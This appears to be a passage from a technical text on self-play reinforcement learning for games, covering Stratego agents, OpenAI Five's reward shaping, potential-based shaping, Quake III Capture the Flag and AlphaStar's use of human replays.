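In Stratego, two players each arrange 40 pieces on their side of a board and try to capture the enemy flag. Neither player can see what an opposing piece is until it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker. AlphaZero's search requires the exact position, and the search methods that work for poker require far too much computation with this many possibilities.

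Hidden information also means that the best strategy has to be partly random, because a player who always puts the flag in the same corner will soon lose it. The aim is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. In rock, paper, scissors, this means playing each option a third of the time. Ordinary self-play can circle around an equilibrium without settling on it.

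Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent called DeepNash by self-play, with no search and no human games. To stop the cycling, they changed the reward. An agent's reward falls when it makes an action more likely than a reference policy does, and rises when its opponent does the same. On average, this works as a KL penalty on each player. Once the policy settles, it becomes the reference for the next round of training.

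The paper demonstrates the method on matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, so at equilibrium both choose heads half the time. Suppose the reference policy plays heads 99.9% of the time for both players. With a penalty weight of 0.2, the first round settles with the matching player choosing heads 89.6% of the time and the other player 26.3%. With these policies as the new reference, the second round settles at about 47% and 39%, much closer to equilibrium. A proof guarantees that the rounds converge for simple games like this one, while the evidence for Stratego is how well the agent plays.

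DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the online platform Gravon and reached third place in its rankings. It also learned what human players would call bluffing. In one game it chased a strong enemy piece with a weak scout, as if the scout were its most powerful piece. The opponent tried to trap the scout with a spy but lost the spy.

The result has some qualifications. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, helped the team find weaknesses in successive versions, and hand-written rules removed obvious mistakes during play. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) add in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that most strong players had left Gravon by then, and that DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked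 players it met.

Sokota and colleagues built a much stronger agent, Ataraxos, which also learned from scratch by self-play. In 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, it won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that it would not adapt to him, and had three weeks to look for weaknesses. Ataraxos trained on 163 million games for less than $8,000, while DeepNash took about 5.5 billion games and an estimated $3 million or more.

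Ataraxos also uses a penalty to prevent cycling, but its reference policy moves at random. The penalty and the agent's updates are both large early in training and shrink over time. The agent stays weak if the penalty shrinks too slowly, but if it shrinks too quickly, the agent becomes predictable, stops improving and is often easy to exploit.

During training, Ataraxos picks its moves directly from its network, without search. A value function assigns credit to individual moves, and the network trains only on those with large estimated advantages, positive or negative. In real games, Ataraxos also searches, using a second network to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Search raised its rating from 2,095 to 2,218, which would give it an expected score of about 67% against the version without search. This gain is useful but much smaller than the gain from search in Go.

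A network can beat a top player without search, at least in a smaller version of Stratego with eight pieces a side. The network alone beat Niemeijer by 26 games to 21, with 3 draws. With search, it won by 31 games to 14, with 5 draws.

### Which advantages mattered

An agent learned to win at Stratego by self-play, without full information or a search to guide its training. Full information makes self-play simpler, since AlphaZero needed no special measures against cycling. Searching with a perfect simulator gives the policy a better target at every move, but a good value function can also solve the credit assignment problem.

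Generals.io is a strategy game with hidden information, like Stratego, but it is played in real time. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for it with an ordinary policy gradient, rewarding only wins and losses. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. They found that averaging the network's parameters over training consistently gave a stronger player than using the latest ones. Averaging may help partly by smoothing out swings in strategy, though it can also reduce ordinary training noise.

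Agents can learn by playing with copies of themselves even when they share a goal. Sokota and colleagues used the same approach for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. When both players used search, they got a perfect score in 78% of two-player games. But players also earn points for partial success in Hanabi, so a beginner can learn from more than wins and losses. When winning is the only reward, a beginner depends much more on having an equally matched opponent.

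All of these agents also had exact rules and could practise very quickly. Ataraxos's simulator handled millions of moves per second, and Straka and colleagues' simulator ran at over 40 million frames per second on one graphics processor. None of the experiments removed this advantage, so they don't show that self-play from wins and losses would work in a game where practice is slow or expensive.

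## Reward shaping: how OpenAI Five was paid for intermediate gains

OpenAI Five also learned by self-play, but it had no search to find better moves, and a match of Dota 2 has about 250 times as many steps as a game of chess. Its builders therefore rewarded it during the match for things that good players try to do, such as gathering gold and destroying towers. Researchers call this *reward shaping*. It helps with exploration, because a beginner can get some of these rewards by luck, and with credit assignment, because each reward comes soon after the actions that earned it. But the agent may learn to collect the extra rewards instead of winning.

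### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point (their account is quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

The same thing can happen in the four-square corridor. Suppose every step to the right earns a bonus of 0.5, steps to the left carry no penalty, and the episode has no time limit. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight to the diamond collects 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 1.5, or about 2.17. An agent that paces between squares 0 and 1 forever collects 0.5 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …), or about 2.63, so the bonus makes pacing more rewarding than reaching the diamond.

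A year after the bicycle experiment, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add bonuses safely. The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any estimate of how promising the situation is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that the policies that are best with this bonus are exactly the ones that are best without it. To see why, we can add up the discounted bonuses over an episode of n steps:

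[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the potential is zero when the episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent can't change where it starts, so the bonus shifts the return of every policy by the same amount.

In the corridor, let the potentials of squares 0, 1 and 2 be 0, 0.5 and 1, and let the potential be 0 once the agent has the diamond. A step from square 0 to square 1 earns a bonus of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. The step back gives −0.5, which is −0.45 after one step of discounting, so pacing back and forth earns nothing. An agent that walks straight to the diamond gets bonuses of 0.45, 0.40 and −1. After discounting, the final −1 cancels the two earlier bonuses, so the agent's return is 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.81 × (1 −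 1) = 0.81, the same as without the bonuses.

Giving reward early can make learning much faster. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the value function of the best policy, which in the corridor is 0.81, 0.90 and 1. Every step to the right then brings a total reward of 0, and every step to the left brings an immediate loss of between 0.08 and 0.19. The agent can find the best action by looking one step ahead, without having to stumble on the diamond first. A designer who already knew this function would not need to train the agent, so in practice the potential is a rough guess. For a maze where the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, Ng and colleagues based the potential on the number of flags collected so far. Each new flag raised it by a fifth of the estimated length of the journey.

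Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any bonus without this form can change the best policy in some task, so a designer needs to know more about the task to use one safely. Their theorem concerns only which policies are best and does not guarantee that an agent will find one in a limited amount of training.

### What OpenAI Five earned

Berner and colleagues wrote their reward function at the start of the project, based on what they knew about the game, and made only minor changes later. In Dota 2, three paths called lanes connect the two bases, and towers guard each lane. Each side's weaker units, called creeps, march along the lanes and attack whatever they meet. Where a lane enters a base, there are two barracks, and destroying them strengthens the attackers' creeps. These are the main rewards:

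| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the match | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5, depending on its position | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Change in the ancient's health | 5 × the fraction of full health | Every hero on the team |
| Taking the Aegis, an item that revives a dead hero | 5 | Every hero on the team |
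| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | The hero concerned |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per point | The hero concerned |
| Gaining or losing health | 2 × the change in a score from 0 to 1 | The hero concerned |
| Dying | −1 | The hero concerned |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero concerned |
| Being in the wrong lane | −0.15 per second | The hero concerned |

The team penalized killing an enemy to reduce the total reward for a kill, which also brings a lot of gold and experience. The health score gives more weight to health when a hero has little of it. Falling from full health to half lowers the score by 0.56, while falling from half to zero lowers it by 1.44, on top of the penalty for dying. Two-thirds of the reward for destroying a building comes gradually as it loses health and the rest when it falls, so even a team too weak to destroy a tower gets some reward for attacking it.

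The program then adjusts these rewards in three ways. First, it subtracts the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward. If all ten heroes gain 100 gold, each hero's reward is 0.6 minus 0.6, or 0. OpenAI (2018) explains that this prevents the agents from finding "positive-sum situations". Without the subtraction, both teams could get high rewards in self-play by gathering gold and never attacking each other.

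The program also multiplies every reward except the one for winning by

0.6^(T/10)

where T is the number of minutes since the match began. Heroes grow far stronger during a match, and one that struggled to kill a single creep early on can later kill many at once. Without the multiplier, most of the reward would come late in the match, and training would neglect the opening.

Finally, the heroes share their rewards to a degree that the team called *team spirit*, written τ. If hero i earns ρᵢ and the average for its team is mean(ρ), the hero receives

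rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τ × mean(ρ)

Suppose one hero gains 500 gold, worth a reward of 3.0 at the start of a match, and the others gain nothing. With team spirit τ = 0, that hero keeps the whole reward. With τ = 0.3, it receives 2.28 and each teammate receives 0.18. With τ = 1, all five receive 0.6. Changing τ doesn't affect what each hero receives from a team reward, such as the 5 for winning, so raising it makes winning more important relative to a hero's own gold.

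Intermediate rewards can add up to more than the reward for winning, which is 5. Destroying all the enemy buildings in one lane earns each hero 21.75: 2.25, 3 and 4.5 for the three towers, and 6 for each of the two barracks.

| Time in the match | Multiplier | One lane's buildings | 1,000 gold | Winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 21.75 | 6.00 | 5 |
| 10 minutes | 0.6 | 13.05 | 3.60 | 5 |
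| 20 minutes | 0.36 | 7.83 | 2.16 | 5 |
| 30 minutes | 0.216 | 4.70 | 1.30 | 5 |
| 45 minutes | 0.100 | 2.18 | 0.60 | 5 |

The figures for buildings assume that all five fall at once, and they leave out discounting and the gold and experience that the attackers also collect. The subtraction step changes the comparison little because it gives the enemy a matching loss in each case. Each defender loses 21.75 times the multiplier when the buildings fall, and 5 when the match is lost. Even so, destroying one lane's buildings at 30 minutes earns about as much reward as winning the match, and destroying them earlier earns more.

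### Where the guarantee fails

Berner and colleagues modelled this reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but they note that the theorem's guarantees do not apply. They don't explain why, but we can find several reasons in the formulas.

The biggest departure from the theorem is that the agent keeps its bonuses. The theorem requires the potential to return to zero at the end of the match, so that only the result counts. Without that requirement, a team can in principle lose and still finish with more reward than the winners. Suppose a team destroys one lane's buildings at 20 minutes, which gives each of its heroes 7.83. At 50 minutes the enemy does the same, then destroys the last two towers and the ancient. Because the multiplier has fallen to 0.078, losing those buildings subtracts only 2.43 from each hero on the first team, and the defeat subtracts another 5. If everything else is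 even and we ignore discounting, each hero on the losing team finishes with about +0.4 and each winner with about −0.4.

The multiplier causes a similar problem with health. A hero that regains some health at 5 minutes and loses the same amount at 25 minutes receives 0.77 of the full reward for the gain, but a penalty of only 0.28 of that full amount for the loss. The problem is worse with gold, because the agent isn't penalized for losing it. A hero that gains 100 gold, loses it by dying and gains it again receives the reward twice, though it is also penalized for dying.

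Heroes lost reward for being in the wrong lane, and no matching reward offset this penalty. At the start of a match, 33 seconds in the wrong lane took away as much reward as a victory gave. The team added the penalty because its agents had begun to move as a group of five in one lane, which brought quick rewards but gave up the resources in the other two. In each training match, the team assigned every hero to some of the lanes at random, and OpenAI says the penalty stopped at a randomly chosen time. A later test found that the penalty had made little difference.

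Subtracting the enemies' rewards and applying team spirit are harmless in this respect, because if every hero's bonus had the potential-based form, any fixed mixture of the ten bonuses would have it too.

A reward that falls outside the theorem can still work well if collecting it usually helps the agent win. Gold buys items that make heroes stronger, and a team has to destroy towers to reach the ancient. The Blizzard score that misled DeepMind's StarCraft II agents in 2017 also rose with resources, but it didn't reward destroying enemy buildings, which earned OpenAI Five some of its largest rewards. Agents could also win despite small errors in their rewards. OpenAI later found that the code that beat amateur teams in 2018 had a bug that gave heroes a large negative reward for reaching level 25.

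### Ten months of training

The team trained the policy with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far one batch of data can change the policy. PPO divides an action's new probability by its probability when the agent took it, and stops encouraging further change once this ratio falls below 0.8 or rises above 1.2. For example, if a hero attacked with probability 0.10 and the attack turned out well, training on that batch raises the probability to about 0.12 and then stops.

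In 80% of training games the agent played against its current self, and in the other 20% it played against older versions to guard against forgetting. The computers running the games sent data for training after every 256 steps, or about 34 seconds of play. Early in the project, they sent data only after a match ended. By then it could be several hours old, and updates based on it were often useless or harmful.

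Shorter pieces also make intermediate rewards more useful. A match of 20,000 steps has about 78 pieces, and only the last one contains the result. For the others, the algorithm has to rely on intermediate rewards and the value function's estimate of later rewards.

Training ran from June 30, 2018 to April 22, 2019, but restarts and reversals left 180 days of useful training. Between 480 and 1,536 graphics processors updated the network at any one time, while at least 80,000 processor cores ran the games. By the time of its match against the world champions, OpenAI Five had used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation for these updates (one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second). OpenAI (2019) estimates that the agent had by then played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota 2.

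Training with more computation made OpenAI Five much stronger. In August 2018, it lost both of its matches against professionals at The International, the main Dota 2 championship. OpenAI then kept training the same agent until it had used eight times as much computation. On April 13, 2019, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, in two straight games that lasted 38 and 21 minutes. According to OpenAI, this version won 99.9% of its games against the one from August, although they played on a newer version of Dota 2 that the older agent had not trained on. When OpenAI opened the agent to the public a few days later, 29 of the 3,193 teams that played it won at least once.

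Much of the computation went into training OpenAI Five while its design was still changing. The team added observations, actions and items and enlarged the network, using techniques they called surgery to preserve what the agent had already learned. They later trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final design. Training took two months and about 150 petaflop/s-days, and Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. But Rerun used the same kind of shaped reward, so neither agent shows how well one rewarded only for wins and losses would have played at this scale.

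### Training on wins and losses alone

Berner and colleagues tested this at a small scale by removing all the intermediate rewards, leaving only the result of the match, and using the one-hour horizon instead of the three-minute one. To their surprise, the agent learned to beat a scripted bot consistently. It reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, compared with 100 to 105 for the bot. That gap is about six steps on the scale, where a player one step above another wins 80% of their games.

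However, the agent needed far more practice than one trained with the shaped reward. The researchers watched its games and thought it played the opening less well but had learned to coordinate fights towards the end. We would expect this if credit for the result spreads backwards slowly from the last few minutes.

OpenAI had found something similar a year earlier with a simpler version of the game, in which one hero plays against another. An agent rewarded only for winning or losing took about ten times as long to train and stalled for a while in the middle. It reached a rating of 70, the level of a semi-professional, while the best agent with shaped rewards reached 90. (Ratings for the two versions of the game are not comparable.)

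In both tests, the result of the match was enough for an agent to start learning. DeepMind's 2017 StarCraft II agents never won with this kind of reward, but they faced a scripted opponent. In self-play, one team wins even if both play terribly. Creeps also attack buildings without instructions, which probably helps matches between beginners end.

The five-hero test doesn't show whether the intermediate rewards were necessary to beat OG. The agent that beat OG had a rating of 254, about twelve steps above the agent trained on results alone. The test was a single small run, and nobody knows where it would have levelled off with ten months of training. The agent also didn't learn everything from wins and losses, because hand-written rules bought its items, chose which abilities to improve and controlled the courier that delivered purchases. An untrained agent that had to discover good items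 by itself would have had a harder exploration problem. The two agents also differed in their horizons as well as their rewards, though the test would have made little sense with a horizon of three minutes.

The agents learned some skills without the specific rewards the team had expected them to need. For the one-hero game, OpenAI had used a specific reward to train an agent to block creeps, which means walking in front of its own creeps to slow them down. A team member later left an agent training on a two-hero version while on vacation, and returned to find that it had learned to block creeps without that reward.

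### Giving more weight to winning

Besides removing rewards, designers can shift the balance between intermediate gains and victory by changing the horizon. Suppose a team will win a 45-minute match and 35 minutes have passed. With a 180-second horizon, the discounted value of the win is only 0.18, and a hero that keeps its own gold earns as much by picking up about 180 gold immediately. With the 840-second horizon that OpenAI Five had by the end of training, the discounted value is 2.45, or about 2,400 gold.

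This suggests another possible reason why the skilled agent won more often with a longer horizon in the test by Berner and colleagues. They took the higher win rate as evidence about credit assignment, but the longer horizon also brought the training reward closer to the designers' objective. The agent may therefore have improved partly because training gave more weight to winning. The test can't separate these effects because the intermediate rewards were present throughout.

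Team spirit (τ) involves a similar trade-off. The designers ultimately wanted τ = 1, where each hero benefits only as much as the team does. But sharing rewards fully makes credit assignment harder, because much of a hero's reward then has nothing to do with its own actions. OpenAI Five therefore trained with τ = 0.3 at first and τ = 1 at the end.

The team tested this choice early in training. Selfish heroes, with a team spirit of τ = 0, learned fastest up to a TrueSkill rating of about 125. At ratings of 150 and 175, a team spirit of 0.5 gave the fastest progress. The researchers expected τ = 1 to be best later on but did not test this. Rerun overtook OpenAI Five with a team spirit of only 0.8, so full reward sharing was evidently not needed to reach that level.

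Under both schedules, the agent first learns skills from near-term, individual rewards, and training then shifts its incentives towards the result of the match. The designers still had to choose the rewards, their sizes and the timing of each change by hand.

### Evolving the rewards in Quake III

At DeepMind, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) used an algorithm for part of this job when they trained agents to play Capture the Flag in the shooting game Quake III Arena (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*). Two teams of two try to carry the enemy's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Tagging an opponent sends them back to their base and makes them drop the flag if they have it. The agents saw only the pixels on their screens, and most matches took place on a new,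 randomly generated map.

The game's own points system gives a player 6 points for capturing a flag, 5 if a teammate captures it, 2 for tagging an enemy carrying a flag, and 1 each for picking up a flag, returning one, or tagging anyone else. The researchers let the weights of 13 events, including these, change during training.

Thirty agents trained at once, each with its own reward weights. Every agent used ordinary reinforcement learning to increase its own weighted total of rewards. A second process compared pairs of agents by their estimated chance of beating each other. An agent that fell too far behind copied the better one's network and reward weights, and each copied reward weight then had a 5% chance of changing by 20% up or down. A set of reward weights could therefore spread only if agents trained on it won matches, so the second process kept adjusting the training reward to serve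 the designers' objective.

The best weights changed as the agents improved. Early in training, agents gave themselves a large reward for picking up the enemy flag. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the enemy score both doubled. Around the same time, the agents defended their home base more often. OpenAI Five's weights, by contrast, stayed nearly fixed from its first games to its match against OG.

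After about 450,000 games each, the agents were better than strong human players. In a tournament with 40 people, a pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. Two professional game testers practised against the agents for 12 hours. They found a reliable way to win on one fixed map by learning which routes the agents preferred, but still won only 25% of their games on random maps.

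An agent trained by self-play with the game's standard points also improved but levelled off below the strong human players. It lacked several other features of the full system, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of evolving the rewards. Two other versions, which both used a population of agents, differed only in whether their reward weights were standard or evolved. In a practice game without opponents, which neither version had trained on, pairs of agents scored 14 flags per match with standard weights and 23 with evolved weights. The full system, whose network also had a memory working at two speeds, scored 37.

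Jaderberg and colleagues also tried rewarding an agent only for the result of each match, and it learned nothing. One likely reason for the difference from the Dota 2 experiments is that a beginner in Capture the Flag almost never scores, since it has to find the enemy base, pick up the flag and get home again. Most matches between beginners would therefore end in a 0–0 draw, which gave a reward of 0.

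A second possible explanation is the discount factor, which was 0.99 at 15 steps per second, giving a horizon of less than seven seconds. A reward one minute away kept only about 0.01% of its weight, so winning or losing had almost no effect on what the agent learned to do before the final moments of a match. OpenAI's test had a horizon of one hour. The Quake agent could not learn from wins and losses with these settings, but it might have done so with a longer horizon.

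The evolved reward also depended on human knowledge. The researchers chose the 13 events and decided whether each was a reward or a penalty, and the random changes could alter a weight's size but not its sign. The method also requires training a whole population of agents side by side. That was practical for five-minute matches of Capture the Flag, but OpenAI had put most of its computing power into training a single Dota 2 agent.

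## Human replays: what imitation added to AlphaStar

AlphaStar's builders used recorded human games to guide its training, whereas OpenAI Five's builders chose by hand which events to reward. AlphaStar first learned to imitate people and then trained on wins and losses, while the recordings continued to influence what it tried.

Suppose an agent has learned to fight with ground units. Building aircraft takes a long series of correct steps, and an agent that builds a few and flies them badly will lose more often than before. Training then makes the agent less likely to build aircraft, even if mastering them would help it win more. Vinyals and colleagues thought simple exploration was highly unlikely to get past this stage, because the agent would have to build aircraft and use them well over thousands of steps, as human players had already learned to do.

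### Imitating the replays

The team started with behavioural cloning on 971,000 replays from players with a rating (MMR) above 3,500, roughly the top 22%. They trained one network for each of the game's three races. Each network predicts a human action in parts: what to do, how long to wait before acting again, which units to use and where to send them. Each prediction depends on the parts already chosen, so the network never has to compare all 10²⁶ possible actions at once.

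The team also extracted a summary of the player's strategy, called z, from each replay. z lists the first 20 units and buildings the player built, in order, and the types of units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game. The network received z 90% of the time and a blank the other 10%, so it learned to play both with and without it.

The researchers then continued training on 16,000 winning replays from players rated above 6,200. In games between two Protoss players, this raised the win rate against the Elite bot, the strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat, from 87% to 96%. On Battle.net, the official online server, the three imitating agents had an average rating of 3,699, which is better than 84% of players. But this is only slightly above the lowest-rated players in the original data, and more than 2,500 points below the experts in the final 16,000 games, whose actions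 the agents had learned to imitate.

Imitation may need far fewer games than AlphaStar used. *SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar agent that plays Terran. Whether it trained on 4,638, 15,579 or 105,034 replays, its win rate against the Elite bot peaked slightly above 70%. The largest set helped only when the network also processed more data per update. The quality of the players made more difference, as about 17,000 replays from players rated above 5,300 gave a peak of around 85%.

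Predicting human actions more accurately doesn't always make an agent play better. Liu, Pang and colleagues built a small copy of AlphaStar and trained it on 90 replays for *On Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft II* (2022). After eight passes through the data, the agent predicted 19% of action types correctly and won 5% of its test games. After 100 passes, it predicted 93% correctly and won no games, probably because it had memorised the replays.

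### Training on the result

Next, the agents trained by reinforcement learning against each other, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. To help with credit assignment, the value function also took the opponent's observations as input during training. This is allowed because the agent doesn't use its value function in real games. In a test against fixed opponents, agents trained this way won 82% of their games on average, compared with 22% for agents whose value function used only their own observations.

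The team also developed an update rule called UPGO, which credits an action with what follows as long as the agent's later choices are at least as good as the value function predicts. Once the agent makes a worse choice, the rule uses the value estimate in place of the rest of the game, so a good attack isn't penalized for a blunder five minutes later. Adding UPGO raised the average win rate in the same test from 73% to 82%.

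Reinforcement learning started from the imitating network's parameters to help with exploration, so the agent could gather resources, build an army and finish a match from its first practice game. The team also added a KL penalty and a reward for following human build orders, to preserve what the agent had learned from people.

### The KL penalty

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, write the objective of an agent with a KL penalty as

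U(π) = u(π) − λ × D(π ‖ τ)

Here u(π) is the expected reward of the agent's policy π, τ is a reference policy that imitates people, and D is the KL divergence between the two. The weight λ determines how much the agent pays for being different. If the agent has just one decision to make, the policy that maximises U is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ)

where Q(a) is the expected reward of action a, and the symbol ∝ means that we scale the results to add up to 1. The agent starts from the human probabilities and increases those of actions that lead to better results.

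Suppose that a player can choose one of three openings:

| Opening | Human probability | Expected result | Best policy with λ = 1 | Best policy with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 60% | 0 | 55% | 8% |
| Less common | 39% | 0.2 | 44% | 38% |
| Rare | 1% | 0.6 | 2% | 54% |

With a heavy penalty, the agent hardly ever plays the rare opening, even though it's the best one. With a lighter penalty, the agent plays it more than half the time, and as λ approaches zero, almost always. But under this formula, an opening that people never played would keep a probability of zero, however good it was.

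The divergence also depends on which policy comes first. Suppose people attack early in 10% of games, while the agent does so in only 0.1%. The divergence is 0.10 with the agent's policy first, as in the formula above, and 0.37 with the human policy first. The second version puts more pressure on an agent to keep all the strategies people use, and it is common in distillation, which trains one network to match another's outputs. DeepMind's blog post *AlphaStar* (2019) describes AlphaStar's penalty as a form of distillation that biases exploration towards human strategies.

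An agent can stay close to human play and still become much stronger than the network it started from. Jacob and colleagues added search to networks that imitate chess and Go players, favouring moves to which the network gives a high probability. With some settings, the combination won over 90% of its games against the network alone and also predicted human moves more accurately. One explanation is that people also look ahead, while a network trained only to imitate them does not do so explicitly.

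### Following a human build order

In some training games, the main agents received a z taken from a random human replay and earned extra rewards for following it. One of these rewards depended on the *edit distance* between the human's build order and the agent's. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list into the other.

For example, suppose the human player built

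worker, pylon, worker, gateway, gas extractor, cybernetics core

and the agent built

worker, pylon, gateway, gas extractor, gateway.

Deleting the second worker and replacing the cybernetics core with a gateway turns the first list into the second, so the edit distance is 2. If the agent had built the core instead of a second gateway, the distance would be 1, and the agent would have received a higher reward.

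A second type of reward compared everything that appeared in the agent's game with everything that appeared in the human game. It used the *Hamming distance*, the number of entries that differ between two lists of equal length. If the human game included aircraft and the agent's did not, the distance went up by 1. Each type of reward was active only 25% of the time, and each had its own value function.

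These rewards help with the aircraft problem because an agent that has to follow an aircraft strategy keeps practising it even while it loses, and may eventually play it well enough to win. In other games the agent received no z and could choose its own strategy.

### The league

An agent that practises many strategies still needs opponents that exploit its weaknesses. In StarCraft II, one strategy can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first, so an agent risks cycling through strategies and forgetting how to beat earlier ones. The team therefore trained 12 agents together in a "league" and regularly added frozen copies of them as opponents. By the end, the league contained almost 900 players.

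Each race had one *main agent*, which had to beat every other agent in the league. It also had one *main exploiter*, which looked for weaknesses in the current main agents, and two *league exploiters*, which looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. Exploiters didn't need to be good all-round players. A main exploiter joined the league once it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after a fixed amount of training. It then restarted from the imitating network's parameters. A league exploiter had a 25% chance of restarting this way each time it added a copy to the league. Many of the league's new counter-strategies therefore also started from human play.

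A rule called prioritised fictitious self-play chose many of the opponents. If an agent's win rate against a player was x, its chance of facing that player was proportional to a weight. The usual weight was (1 − x)ᵖ, where a larger p concentrated training on the hardest opponents. Main exploiters and struggling main agents instead used x(1 − x), the variance of a win-or-lose result, which favoured opponents of similar strength.

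With three possible opponents and p = 2, the two weights give these probabilities:

| Win rate against the opponent | Chance of a game with (1 − x)² | Chance of a game with x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 71% | 32% |

Main agents used the first weight to choose past players as opponents in half of their games. They played 35% of their games against the latest main agents, and 15% against old main agents that they could no longer beat and past main exploiters.

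In smaller experiments by Vinyals and colleagues, agents trained with this mixture had an Elo rating of 1,540, close to the 1,519 of agents trained with ordinary self-play. But an agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions averaged only 46% with self-play, compared with about 70% with the mixture. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824.

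After 44 days in the full league, AlphaStar reached Battle.net ratings of 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. These ratings average about 2,350 points above those of the agents trained only by imitation, a large enough gap for AlphaStar to beat them almost every time. The opponents didn't know who they were playing, so the ratings don't measure how AlphaStar would do against someone who could study it over many games.

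### Removing the human data

Vinyals and colleagues measured how much human data contributed by training agents with less of it. They rated these agents on a scale where a bot that does nothing scores zero.

| Agent | Elo |
|---|---|
| Human starting parameters, KL penalty and rewards for following z | 1,540 |
| Human starting parameters and KL penalty | 1,400 |
| Human starting parameters only | 1,020 |
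| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Built-in Elite bot | 603 |
| Built-in Very Easy bot | 418 |
| No human data | 149 |
| Bot that does nothing | 0 |

Without human data, the agent was rated below the easiest built-in bot. When it took only its starting parameters from the human replays, reinforcement learning raised its rating just 84 points above that of imitation alone. The paper approximates the chance of winning as Φ(gap/400), so an 84-point lead means winning about 58% of games. The KL penalty added another 380 points and z another 140. The agent with all three should beat the one trained only by imitation about 93% of the time.

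This suggests the agent needed human guidance throughout training. DeepMind's explanation is that some strategies are easier to improve than others, so ordinary reinforcement learning concentrates on those and abandons the rest. The abandoned strategies then look even less effective because the agent no longer plays them well.

The experiment was much smaller than AlphaStar's full training run. It used one map and only Protoss-versus-Protoss games, with no exploiters. Each agent trained for at most 10¹⁰ steps, which the full system could process in a little over two days. An agent without human data might have improved a lot over the full run's 44 days. The experiment therefore doesn't establish the claim in DeepMind's blog post that there would be "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies without prior knowledge.

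The comparison may also have favoured human data. The test opponents came from AlphaStar's own training, which relied on replays, and 17 of them specialised in strategies chosen by hand. An agent that had practised human strategies was better prepared for these opponents. The team had also chosen the network's design based on how well it learned from replays. They added the ingredients in a fixed order, so we don't know how well the KL penalty or z would have worked without the human starting parameters.

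### What the agents were trained to maximise

Starting from human parameters changes where training begins but not what it rewards. The KL penalty and the rewards for following z do change this. If we leave out technical terms, AlphaStar's training increased

result of the match + reward for following z − λ × divergence from human play

For example, suppose a new strategy would raise the agent's win rate from 50% to 55%. With no draws, the expected result rises from 0 to 0.1. Switching improves the training objective only if the penalty, including the weight λ, rises by less than 0.1. Otherwise the objective favours the more human strategy, although it wins less often.

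The rewards for following z can also conflict with winning, because an agent may score more by completing a poor build order than by abandoning it. But AlphaStar played without z on Battle.net, and in training it earned these rewards only when it was given a z. The rewards could still indirectly affect its play without z, because it used the same network either way. The KL penalty influenced its play against people more directly.

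The agent learned several ways to win by imitation, but the match result still determined which of them worked best. Otherwise, the large improvement over the imitating agents would be hard to explain. Adding the penalty raised the agent's rating, so it also seems to have helped the agent win, at least within the limits of the experiment. It might not help indefinitely, because a penalty that keeps the agent from forgetting useful strategies early in training could later keep it from finding better ones.

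Liu and colleagues criticise AlphaStar for depending too heavily on human knowledge, and argue that it created no new tactics as a result. Wang and colleagues' agent, SCC, also started from parameters learned from human play and was trained with a KL penalty and rewards for following z, yet it still played in unusual ways. It won a live match using large numbers of landed Vikings, fighters that can also walk on the ground. Human players rarely used this strategy, and some began to copy it.

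### Smaller versions of AlphaStar

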